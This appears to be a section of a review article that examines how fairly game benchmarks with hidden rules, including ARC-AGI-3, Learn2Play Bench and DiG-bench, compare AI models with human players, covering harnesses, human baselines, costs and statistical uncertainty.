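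These two results only weakly support that conclusion. tr87 is not among the three games the researchers reportedly worked with, so the harness apparently carried over to at least one new game. Few people finished bp35 either (2 of 14). The jump to 97.1% does show that the model could read the screens and use the controls, and that something else had limited its earlier score.

OpenAI argues instead that deleting a model's earlier reasoning tests the model in a condition it was not trained for and that few customers use. It says its models learn to play, code and browse with that reasoning in view, and that its products keep it.

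The human sessions support OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize's participants had no instructions or external tools, but they remembered their thinking from the previous move. They also took experience from one game to the next, whereas a model's notes last for only one game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an average of nine games per session, although its totals imply about six. ARC Prize states that it tries to use the same procedure for people and machines, but a model that has to reconstruct its plan after every move is not playing under the same conditions as the human participants.

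Comparing the harnesses with the human sessions supports ARC Prize's position on specialised tools. People couldn't retrieve an exact copy of any earlier screen, read off a pixel's colour or simulate the game. A person with all these tools might have used far fewer moves, so a machine's score with them can't show that it learns as efficiently as the people who set the baseline.

ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet has since taken roughly the same position. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. He admits that this could create a parity problem, because companies offer different settings.

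The standard harness is still useful for comparing models that use the same simple interface. The adapter score is better for comparing a model with people, because people used their ordinary memory during the test. However, the adapter makes it harder for outsiders to check what a model carried forward, because ARC Prize can read the model's notes but not its preserved reasoning.

### Playing by writing a program

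Schema, a harness from Impossible Research and two universities, shows in detail how an agent can play these games well. The language model writes its current understanding of a game as a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. It then works in four steps:

1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every earlier move and lists those the program would have predicted wrongly.
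3. The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a target, which costs no moves in the real game. The target can be the end of the level or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Suppose the agent is playing ls20 and has planned eight moves to carry an orange key to its goal. On the fifth move, the key touches a tile and turns blue, although the program predicted it would stay orange. The harness cancels the remaining three moves. The model adds a rule that this tile changes colours, checks the new program against the whole game so far, and plans again from the current position.

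*Schema* reports scores of 86.1% to 99.2% on the public games for four configurations of three models. The same configurations scored 45.4% to 62.3% in ordinary coding tools that let them write notes and run code, and 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness. The best result came from Claude Fable 5, which used 57% as many moves as the human baseline.

The researchers then removed one part at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten games with the highest human move counts. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8%, removing the check against history lowered it to 62.3%, and removing the planner lowered it to 59.2%. Letting the agent carry on after a failed prediction lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In that version, 58% of moves came after the game had departed from the plan. On one level of ls20, for instance, the agent assumed it could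 reuse a refuelling station, made 42 more moves after the first unexpected result, and ran out of energy.

Planning can save many moves even when a player already knows the rules. The version without a planner took 233 moves on the fifth level of ls20, compared with 65 for the full version, even though it began the level with a program that passed all 252 checks against earlier moves. Liu and colleagues found in their recordings that people also spend many moves on a level after they understand its rules.

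Schema can reject thousands of bad plans in its simulator, while a person often finds out that a plan is bad by trying it. Some of Schema's advantage over people in move count therefore comes from testing plans without making moves rather than from discovering the rules faster, and RHAE can't separate the two.

People often make a move to test a specific idea, and Schema can also plan a route to a test. The theory-building agent EMPA also planned tests, but its designers supplied the language it used to describe rules, whereas Schema's model has to choose which objects and properties to include in its program.

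A model can also succeed without writing a program. In VISTA, it reasons about images in ordinary language, keeps two files of notes and looks back at stored screens when it needs them. With Opus 5, VISTA scored 100% on the public games in 7,302 moves, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Schema and VISTA both keep an exact record of past play and give the model a way to save its conclusions.

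### Public games, private games and the 2026 competition

The results for Schema and VISTA come from the 25 public games, which their developers could study. Newer models may also have been trained on those games or on discussions of them. ARC Prize does not consider public scores a measure of progress towards general intelligence, and it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

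Several widely reported comparisons mixed these conditions. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared to beat Opus 5's 30.2%, comes from public games, while Opus 5's score comes from semi-private ones. Han and colleagues calculate from ARC Prize's records that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the official harness, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's settings. NVIDIA (2026) credits its agent system AVO with raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's semi-private score, but outside developers normally test on the public games. TNW notes that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which are often compared, come from different harnesses.

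It isn't clear whether the public games are easier or harder than the others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones for people and machines, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both did better on the public games in the official harness, which fits the paper's description.

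The ARC Prize 2026 competition provides a stricter test of purpose-built agents. It uses another 55 games that entrants never see, and the agents run without internet access, so they can't use the leading closed models. At the end of June, ARC Prize (2026) gave its first interim award to The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs that runs a 27-billion-parameter model. The Duck plays by writing and running Python code, and drops its oldest messages when it runs out of space. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made it perform worse. The second- and third-placed entries instead showed a model images of the game, asked for its next moves, and kept a running summary of what it had learned.

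*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final with 72.56%, according to results released on 4 December. Another highly ranked entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the ranking that decides the prizes. The agent makes short series of moves to test ideas about the rules, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor.

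The winning score is good evidence against ARC Prize's claim in March that engineered harnesses fail on unseen games. The objection that such scores partly reflect the work of the people who built the harnesses still applies, because every entrant knew what kind of game to prepare for, while the people who set the human baseline didn't.

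## Text games with hidden rules: Learn2Play Bench and DiG-bench

Players of ARC-AGI-3 must interpret a coloured grid as well as discover its rules. Two benchmarks released later in 2026 use text instead. Learn2Play Bench measures how much a player improves over repeated attempts at a game, and DiG-bench tests whether a player can work out a game at all. People appear to do better than machines on both, but both benchmarks compare the most successful people with ordinary machine runs.

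### Twenty games with unexpected rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) describes twenty games whose rules are new or contradict common sense, so that a language model can't rely on what it has read. In SynergyCorp, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. The player reads a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, picks an action and reads the result. Each episode ends with a score.

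Ten of the games are identical in every episode. The other ten keep their rules but change the characters, objects or layout. In Poisoner, for instance, the player serves a king one dish at each of three banquets and learns only whether he accepts it. The king's tastes stay the same when the menus change. In the version the researchers tested, he accepts only dishes that are spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. Every menu has at least one dish that meets all five conditions and at least one that meets only four.

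These ten games test meta-learning more directly than the others because each episode is a new task with the same hidden structure. A player who has worked out the king's tastes can succeed with any menu, whereas choosing the first dish because it worked last time will often fail.

Most games last five episodes. Five harder games last ten episodes and count three times as much, so the two groups contribute equally to the overall result.

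### Four measures of a learning curve

The researchers express every score as a percentage of a reference score for that game. For most games this is the best possible score, and for the rest it is an estimate or the best value they could prove. They then calculate four measures. Suppose a player scores 20, 40, 30, 60 and 50 in five episodes:

- The peak is the best single episode, here 60.
- The mean is the average of all the episodes, here 40.
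- Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few. A five-episode game uses two at each end, so the gain is (60 + 50)/2 − (20 + 40)/2 = 25. A ten-episode game uses three.
- Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores. Here it is (−2 × 20 − 1 × 40 + 0 × 30 + 1 × 60 + 2 × 50)/10 = 8 points per episode.

Gain and slope can rank players differently, because gain gives more weight to long games. Someone who improves by one point per episode has a slope of 1 in any game, but a gain of 3 over five episodes and 7 over ten. In Plague, a game about containing an epidemic, Claude Opus 5.5 did so well from the start that it had almost no room to improve. It averaged 97.3 and had a learning gain of −1.7.

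To check that improvement depends on experience, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 with its memory cleared after every episode. Its learning gain was −5.1, compared with 21.3 in OpenCode, a coding harness that lets a model run commands and keep files. Even with its memory cleared, the model's peak was 53.4, well above its mean of 36.6, so a player with several attempts can reach a fairly good peak without learning from one attempt to the next.

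The gains in OpenCode also don't show that models improve with practice at every game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game.

### How the best people were chosen

Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The students used the same text interface as the agents but could not use AI tools or code. They were paid for taking part, and the highest scorers received a bonus.

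| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
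| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top-performing people reach higher peaks than any agent. But the row for top-performing people uses the highest peak any student reached in each game, so it may combine results from twenty different students. An agent's peak is the average over three separate runs. An agent that peaks at 40, 60 and 80 gets 60, but it would get 80 under the rule for people.

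The published standard deviations show how much this matters. In any set of three numbers, the highest exceeds the average by at least the standard deviation divided by √3. Applying this to each game shows that the best runs of Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, must average at least 86.9, and those of Opus 5.5 in OpenCode at least 84.0. The claimed human lead therefore comes from how the researchers selected the results. If the same rule applied to both sides, Opus 5 would beat the best people, even though it had only three chances per game and people had at least 21.

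Choosing people by their highest score also favors lucky players. In Roommates, the player assigns nine tenants to three rooms and loses points for bad combinations. The best person got a perfect score in the third episode but had a mean of −4.7. If they played all five episodes, their other four scores averaged about −31, so they probably hadn't learned the rules. Opus 5.5's higher mean is better evidence of reliable play, but choosing people by their mean would have produced higher human means.

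The average over all participants avoids the selection problem. By that measure, the agents did much better than people. Of the 31 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode had a lower peak than the human average. However, this average may understate what people can do. The tie-breaking rules imply that some students completed only one episode, which gave them fewer chances at a high peak. Students with no chance of a bonus also had little reason to keep trying.

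### Do people explore more?

Li and colleagues also compared how people and agents behaved in the ten games that stay the same. They measured the similarity between a player's consecutive episodes by doubling the number of actions that matched in order and dividing by the total number of actions in both episodes. If two episodes have ten actions each and six match, the similarity is 12/20, or 0.6. The average similarity was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents.

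The second measure is how often players follow a drop in score with a new personal best, as in the example curve above, where the score drops from 40 to 30 and then rises to 60. People did this in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents in 52 of 238 (22%).

The researchers take this as a sign that people vary their strategies more and recover better from failure, but the evidence is weak. The human data come from the three people with the highest peaks in each game, who are especially likely to have set new bests. The agents were all Opus 5, each with one of six methods for storing experience, and all six scored lower than the same model in OpenCode or Claude Code. One of the six stored nothing, and an agent that can't remember its last attempt is likely to repeat it. With only 39 human cases, the difference in recovery could easily be due to chance.

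Still, the pattern fits other evidence. Reasoning models in the VGDL games also tended to replay winning routes, and Li and colleagues found clear examples in their records. In GemForge, the player combines materials into gems, and those gems into more valuable ones, using eleven hidden recipes. A wrong pair uses up both ingredients and leaves only slag. Since the score depends on what the player holds at the end, a test that could help in later episodes may lower the score in this one.

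The best human player in GemForge reached 99.9 in the fourth episode, while Opus 5.5's peak averaged 50.1. In one run, the earlier model Opus 5 concluded after a failed combination that it couldn't make better gems, and it repeated a plan worth 426 of the possible 791 points. Opus 5's peak averaged 32.1 in OpenCode but 93.9 in Claude Code, so its low scores don't reflect a fixed limit of the model.

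Summaries can also turn one bad result into a lasting mistake. With EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes, Opus 5 saw one pair of gems fail and was then instructed never to try any combination at that level or above. The Kimi K3 model generally did better with its full record of play than with such summaries. Summaries had helped models in the text version of Alchemy, so their value probably depends on whether they preserve the evidence the model needs later.

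Agents did better in RedEye, a mystery set on a ship during a repeating day. A suspicious passenger turns out to be an ally, and the culprit is the owner, who plans to sink the ship for the insurance money. The player has to collect hard evidence and two independent clues before confronting the owner, then call the coast guard in time, win the ally's trust and seal a valve. Accusing someone without evidence ends the episode.

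The best human player in RedEye scored 60 in the second of ten episodes and never beat that score. Opus 5.5's best scores averaged 86.7. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 100 in all three of their runs in OpenCode, but took eight or nine episodes on average.

Persistence may explain part of this difference. In Model Auditor, players test an unfamiliar machine and then predict its outputs, with a new machine each episode. One of the two best human players ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over the five episodes, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. They may have lost interest, or believed they already understood the machines. Opus 5 also wrote programs to search for the rules and check its answers, which the students were not allowed to do. The agents' advantage in this game is therefore weak evidence that they learn better than people.

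### When the surface changes

To test whether agents could apply learned rules to new episodes, Li and colleagues had them play the ten changing games both with new characters, objects or layouts in each episode and with the first episode repeated exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5 when the episode repeated (a learning slope of 4.90, compared with 4.10) but more slowly when it changed (2.23, compared with 3.51). Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly better when the episodes changed.

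In an episode of SynergyCorp, for example, the player has 30 actions to win over a series of bosses with different preferences. Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes which objects on a boss's desk indicated which preferences, so it often chose an effective action immediately and earned the maximum of 137 points. Sonnet 5 tested its options again with each new boss and earned 67.

People played only the version that changes, so the study can't show how much the changes slowed them down.

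### DiG-bench and experiments that don't lead to the goal

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) introduces 70 handmade games. The player sees a short string of characters, often on a single line. Players know that they have to complete a series of levels with limited lives and a limited number of steps per level, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. In one game, they have to discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, characters called knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them.

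Many games also have a "creative mode", where players can experiment without using up the steps allowed for a level. In one game, a player has learned that activating the letter n builds a bridge, but the third level has a barrier that is too wide for the bridge to cross. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on the symbol ~ triples the bridge's length.

Back in the real game, the player can no longer win the level, so they let the remaining steps run out and restart. This time they carry the ~ to the barrier, stand on it, activate the n and cross. They learned how to do this from an experiment that made no direct progress towards the goal.

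To encourage experiments like this, DiG-bench doesn't score the number of steps, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every exploratory move against the player. As a result, DiG-bench scores don't distinguish a quick learner from a slow one as long as both stay within the limits.

Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 and the weakest model won one. On the 20 hardest games, more elaborate harnesses did not improve results for the three models tested both ways. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the harness made an enormous difference. One likely reason for the difference is that even DiG-bench's basic harness preserves a model's reasoning between moves where the provider allows it, and the strings are short enough for most complete games to fit in memory.

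### Giving the model the rules

A model could lose these games because it can't find the rules, or because it plans badly or loses track of what has happened. To separate these possibilities, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions, but no advice on strategy. With the description, Gemini won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 without it. In the remaining game it completed seven of eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using creative mode.

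This is a strong control because, unlike the matched boards in the tile studies, it kept the whole game and removed only the need to discover anything. Gemini won 51 of the 52 games it had previously lost, so poor planning alone can't explain most of those losses. But the descriptions may also have helped with planning by showing which features of a game mattered.

The test doesn't show which part of discovery went wrong. Gemini may have chosen uninformative experiments, or it may have seen the right evidence and failed to draw the conclusion, as V-MPO did in Alchemy. Giving Gemini the record of a successful person's experiments would help distinguish these explanations. The control also covered only Gemini, so it doesn't explain why Opus 5 lost 20 games.

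### ARC-AGI-3 games without the grid

On levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49, which is not a significant difference. This comparison leaves out every level where Gemini got stuck, so it is little evidence about performance on harder levels.

Battleday and colleagues then wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini completed every level. Its best runs averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for the best human plays. The medians were nearly equal, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, so a few very long levels must account for most of the difference in means. The advantage in steps that people had in the original games did not reappear on either measure.

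The researchers suggest that ARC-AGI-3 is difficult partly because it requires seeing and reasoning about space. That is plausible, but the text versions changed more than the display. Some of the original puzzles depend on space, and rewriting them as text may have made them easier to plan as well as to see. A short string also takes up far less memory than a grid of 4,096 cells.

The harness was different too. Gemini may have benefited from keeping its private reasoning between moves, which the official ARC-AGI-3 harness originally discarded. Running one model on both the original and text versions in the same harness would show how much the grid matters.

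### Who beat the seventy games

At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, meaning they had taken no earlier steps in that game. The researchers invited players through their own networks, academics and puzzle-solving communities, and say these players tended to enjoy puzzles. They encouraged players to take their time and use pen and paper, and some plays lasted more than an hour.

They don't report how many people played each game or how many failed, so a game that nearly everyone loses could still count as beaten by people. This standard is looser than ARC-AGI-3's, which requires two successes among about ten players.

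Battleday and colleagues state that they collected human plays only to confirm that the games were beatable, and a single win is enough for that. But their main chart has a line at 100% for people above the models' scores, and the data can't support that comparison. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, contrasts a 20% success rate on the hardest tier with a claim that individual people got 100%, and guesses that AI will reach human parity by the middle of 2027. Battleday and colleagues don't report that any one person beat all the games, or even all those in one tier.

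Counting a game as beaten if any model won it would be closer to the rule used for people. By that count, the models in the basic harness had beaten 57 of the 70 games by August 2026, including 9 of the 20 hardest. The paper's runs ended before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

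## What makes a comparison between people and machines fair

A player who fails at a game may not understand it, or may understand it but be unable to show it. Cognitive scientists call the underlying knowledge competence and the observable behaviour performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still know the past tense of "swim", but most can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction.

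### What a player knows and what a test shows

When psychologists show babies puppet shows, the babies look longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because the difference remained when he didn't need to speak, it is more likely to reflect a real difference in the ability to learn language.

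GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled after OpenAI stopped deleting its earlier reasoning, so the original setup had hidden some of its ability. V-MPO, the agent that played Alchemy, at first seemed to lack the ability being tested, because a simpler display didn't help it, but an extra training task did. Firestone describes a similar change in image classifiers, which tended to identify objects by texture until researchers trained them on pictures where only the shape gave the answer. A difference between people and machines that remains in one fair test may still disappear with different training.

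People need the same allowance, because the clumsy controls of XLand's Small Workstation, or a 60-second limit per level in a brain scanner, can hide what someone has understood. Critics of machines often forget this, or imagine people at their best. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of scoring others against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation".

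Defenders of any machine can also use the distinction to blame its failures on the test. Firestone asks researchers making these comparisons to meet a standard psychologists already apply to studies of infants, which is to either remove a suspected obstacle and test again or argue that it doesn't matter. What counts as an obstacle depends on the question. If a model loses its reasoning after every move, that is an obstacle when the question is whether it can work out rules, but part of the result when the question is how well a particular product works.

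### Three ways to even out the conditions

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifier, only changes that also made the cat look doglike to people could fool it. The equivalent in ARC-AGI-3 would be to take away an agent's simulator and its exact copies of earlier screens.

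Another way to make the comparison fair is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance. Researchers could similarly show people ARC-AGI-3 screens as 4,096 numbers, the form in which the official harness gave them to models. If people then did badly, the display would explain part of the early gap between people and models.

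A fair comparison sometimes requires giving each side its own version of the task. For example, a study of how rats and adults learn from rewards should not pay both in dollars. Firestone gives an example from vision. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Image classifiers declined gradually on the same patches, but they also failed suddenly when researchers used patches selected for machines. The tile studies may have the same problem, because a network made their control boards.

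Some differences remain after all three remedies. Nine image classifiers performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Both were given the same pictures and labels. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. The networks date from the late 2010s, so the result applies to that design rather than to machines in general.

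### Why use new games?

Equal conditions during a test don't help much if one side has practised for it. An agent that has trained on a game for millions of steps, or read its walkthroughs, can play well without learning anything during the test. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends games whose rules, objects or goals are unknown at the start or change during play. A new level of a familiar game isn't enough, because the underlying structure has to be new.

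Ying and colleagues also want a variety of games, including some about physics, some about what another player wants, and some that offer demonstrations or advice. They want average people to find the games intuitive, which favours people by design. They accept this because they want to measure human-like adaptation. Battleday and colleagues made the opposite choice in DiG-bench, which uses short strings of text that they describe as the natural domain of language models. The choice of games could partly explain both people's lead on one kind and a model's success on the other. Testing the same people and models on both kinds would help to show how much it matters.

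A person can play a game for the first time only once, and a published game may end up in the next model's training data. Ying and colleagues therefore propose a process that keeps producing games, for instance by changing the rules or the number of players in existing ones, or by having language models invent mechanics. However, variants of known games would give an advantage to anyone who knows the original, and every new game needs new human players. ARC Prize recorded 2,893 attempts and kept 135 games, or about 21 attempts for each game it kept.

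Winning a game measures understanding only indirectly, because it also requires planning. Ying and colleagues describe an alternative, AutumnBench, which separates exploration from testing. A player first explores a small grid world with no goals or rewards. The player then has to predict a hidden part of the screen, notice when something breaks the world's rules, and make a plan. In one world, adding a grey block lowers a balloon, and a player who has discovered this can spot a frame in which the balloon is in the wrong place. These tests come closer to measuring competence, though they still depend on the player understanding the questions.

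### Recruiting and preparing the players

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, explain how to run the human side of a comparison. They recommend recruiting a reasonably large group of people who have not seen the task and are not on the research team, and paying them fairly. They also recommend a small pilot to check that participants understand the task, and some easy trials to identify anyone who isn't paying attention. They mention that one well-known claim of a classifier surpassing people at labelling images relied on a single human annotator. The Frostbite scores that two researchers set for their own paper would also fail this standard, as would the Atari baseline, which came from a single professional tester.

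ARC-AGI-3's easy first levels could serve as attention checks, but a player who fails one may be confused rather than careless. Excluding confused players overstates how well people perform. Researchers should therefore set the exclusion rule before they see the scores.

Pay influences what players try to do. Cowley and colleagues paid roughly $15 an hour. ARC Prize's fixed fee works out at $77 to $93 an hour, and the $5 bonus for finishing a game added only about 4%. The bonus gave people no reason to save moves, although the benchmark measures models against their move counts. The standard prompt at launch didn't tell models to save moves either, so people and models were even in this respect. But developers who build their own agents know how the score works and can design for it.

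Giving people and models equivalent instructions is harder than it seems. Battleday and colleagues gave both the same description of the DiG-bench task, except that they also advised people to take their time. A short practice game would teach people the controls without revealing any rules, so nobody would fail just because they never tried the arrow keys.

Cowley and colleagues recommend random or balanced game orders because people carry experience from one game to the next. With a random order, researchers could compare people who played a game first in their session with people who played it sixth, and report how much the practice helped.

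### Memory and tools

An experiment by Cowley and colleagues shows one way to allow for differences in memory. They tested whether people and an image classifier could learn a new category from one example. Participants saw five categories of objects, with five examples of each, and then a single example of a sixth category. They then assigned six new objects to these categories. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, and the categories had letters for names, so neither experience nor language was much help. Because a program can store images exactly and people can't, participants also saw a blurred reminder of each category.

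| Accuracy | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials, familiar categories | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy trials, new category | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard trials, familiar categories | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard trials, new category | 70.4% | 36.7% |

A fair comparison needs a strong machine as well as careful treatment of the human participants. The 134 participants did about as well with one example as with five, while the classifier did much worse with one. Part of this apparently large human advantage in learning from one example may come from the choice of program. The classifier picked a category by finding the most similar stored examples, and it had one example of the new category against five of each of the others. The researchers attribute the drop to this imbalance. People may also have matched objects directly to the blurred reminders, despite instructions not to.

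In game benchmarks, the machine player is a model together with its harness. On Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average peak score rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when they moved it from OpenCode to Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. They did not test how much a better interface would raise the scores of the human players, who were students. DiG-bench puts people and models on more equal terms because both can look back at the full record of a game. People may also use pen and paper, which is roughly equivalent to letting a model keep notes, but not to letting it write and run programs.

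### Moves, time and money

*ARC-AGI-3* combines data, time, computation and risk into one measure, the number of moves. A move is comparable between a person and a program, unlike a second of thought, but the count favours whichever player can do more between moves.

Comparing people and machines by money instead of moves can reverse a result. ARC Prize paid people about $13 to $24 for each game they attempted, depending on whether a session averaged nine games or six. Even if only one attempt in five succeeded, a finished game would cost $70 to $125, bonus included. GPT-6 Astra's run with the provider adapter at maximum effort cost about $17,000 for 55 games, or roughly $310 each. Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person but cost more. These figures leave out staff and the testing centre, and the price of running a model can change quickly.

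Limits on spending or time can also decide who wins. In DiG-bench, a run that reached its limit counted as a loss. The limit was $200 per game for most closed models, $100 for GPT-5.5, and 12 hours for open models. People had no such limit on their thinking, and one player reported thinking about the games during dinner.

The best unit of comparison depends on the purpose. Counting moves is sensible when mistakes can cause harm, as with a robot or a patient, while an employer cares more about money. Ying and colleagues suggest measuring performance after several amounts of practice, or counting how many plays an agent needs to reach the human average. Either would show more of the learning process than a single total.

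### Which human result to use

A figure labelled "human" can mean different things, even within one paper. Han and colleagues tested their VISTA harness on three benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline is the middle player among those who completed each level. For AI GameStore, another collection of games, it is the median score of everyone who played, out of 106 people recruited online. For a set of visual puzzles, it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees. A machine that matches the human baseline has matched successful players on ARC-AGI-3, typical players on AI GameStore and graduates on the visual puzzles.

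Leaving out failures similarly makes machines look better than they are. An agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) completed 143 of 183 ARC-AGI-3 levels and scored 59.4% overall. On the levels it completed, it used a median of 0.77 times the human baseline's moves, but that ratio excludes the 40 levels it didn't complete.

The simplest safeguard is to treat people and machines alike. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires researchers to justify a human figure that is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the machine's. They must also report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. These requirements would suit games equally well. Learn2Play Bench would need a good justification for comparing the best student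 in each game with an agent's average run, and DiG-bench would have to report how many people tried each game.

Few reports meet even basic requirements. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the participants and only one gave the screen resolution.

### What a solvability bar lets through

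Some benchmarks use human players only to decide which games to include. ARC-AGI-3 includes a game only if at least two of about ten newcomers finish it. Suppose each of ten newcomers finishes a game with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that nobody finishes is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 12.1%. The game passes with probability 1 − 0.028 − 0.121, or about 85%, even though most people fail it.

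| Each player's chance of finishing | At least 1 of 10 finish | At least 2 of 10 finish | At least 6 of 10 finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 5% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99% | 38% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 85% |

The rule of two rejects nearly every game that people can finish only by luck, which is what its designers need. Requiring a majority would support a much stronger claim about people, but it would also reject 15% of the games that seven in ten people can finish.

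Retesting games that fail weakens any of these rules. Suppose ARC Prize's developers revise each failed game and test it on ten new people. Even if the revisions made no difference, a game with a 30% success rate would pass either the first or the second test about 98% of the time. Passing the second test is therefore weak evidence that a revision helped, although such revisions probably do help.

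### Reporting uncertainty

A sample of ten players also gives only a rough estimate of how hard a game is. If two of the ten finish, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. The game could be one that almost nobody would finish or one that about half of people would.

Move counts are uncertain too. Suppose ten people complete a level, the second-fastest in 24 moves, the sixth-fastest in 40 and the ninth-fastest in 85. ARC-AGI-3 would use 40 as the baseline, so an agent that takes 40 moves would score 100%. But the range from 24 to 85 is a 98% confidence interval for the true median. With a baseline of 24, the same agent would score 36%, and with 85 it would get the maximum of 115%. Much of this error cancels out over more than a hundred levels, but some remains because the same few people set the baselines for every level of a game.

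Machine results need error bars as well. Most of DiG-bench's results come from a single run per game, and Learn2Play Bench uses three, whereas Cowley and colleagues collected 50 human responses for every trial. More runs of the same model would reduce the uncertainty in its score, but reducing the uncertainty in the human baseline requires testing more people.

The table below lists the main comparisons on games with hidden rules. The ARC-AGI-3 row describes the standard harness.

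| Games | People | Human figure | Machine's input | Machine's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile boards with eight rules | 800 in total | Average mistakes | Grid of tiles | Current board |
| XLand | 100 from an internal pool | Median over 30 tasks | Small colour image | Four minutes of play |
| VGDL games, EMPA study | 20 per game | Learning efficiency | List of objects | Inferred rules |
| VGDL games, reasoning models | 32 in a brain scanner | Steps to first win | Text coordinates | Full record |
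| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten per game | Median of those who finished the level | Grid as text | Model's own notes |
| Learn2Play Bench | 21 to 30 students per game | Best student's peak | Text | Depends on harness |
| DiG-bench | Invited puzzle enthusiasts | One win per game | Short string | Full record |
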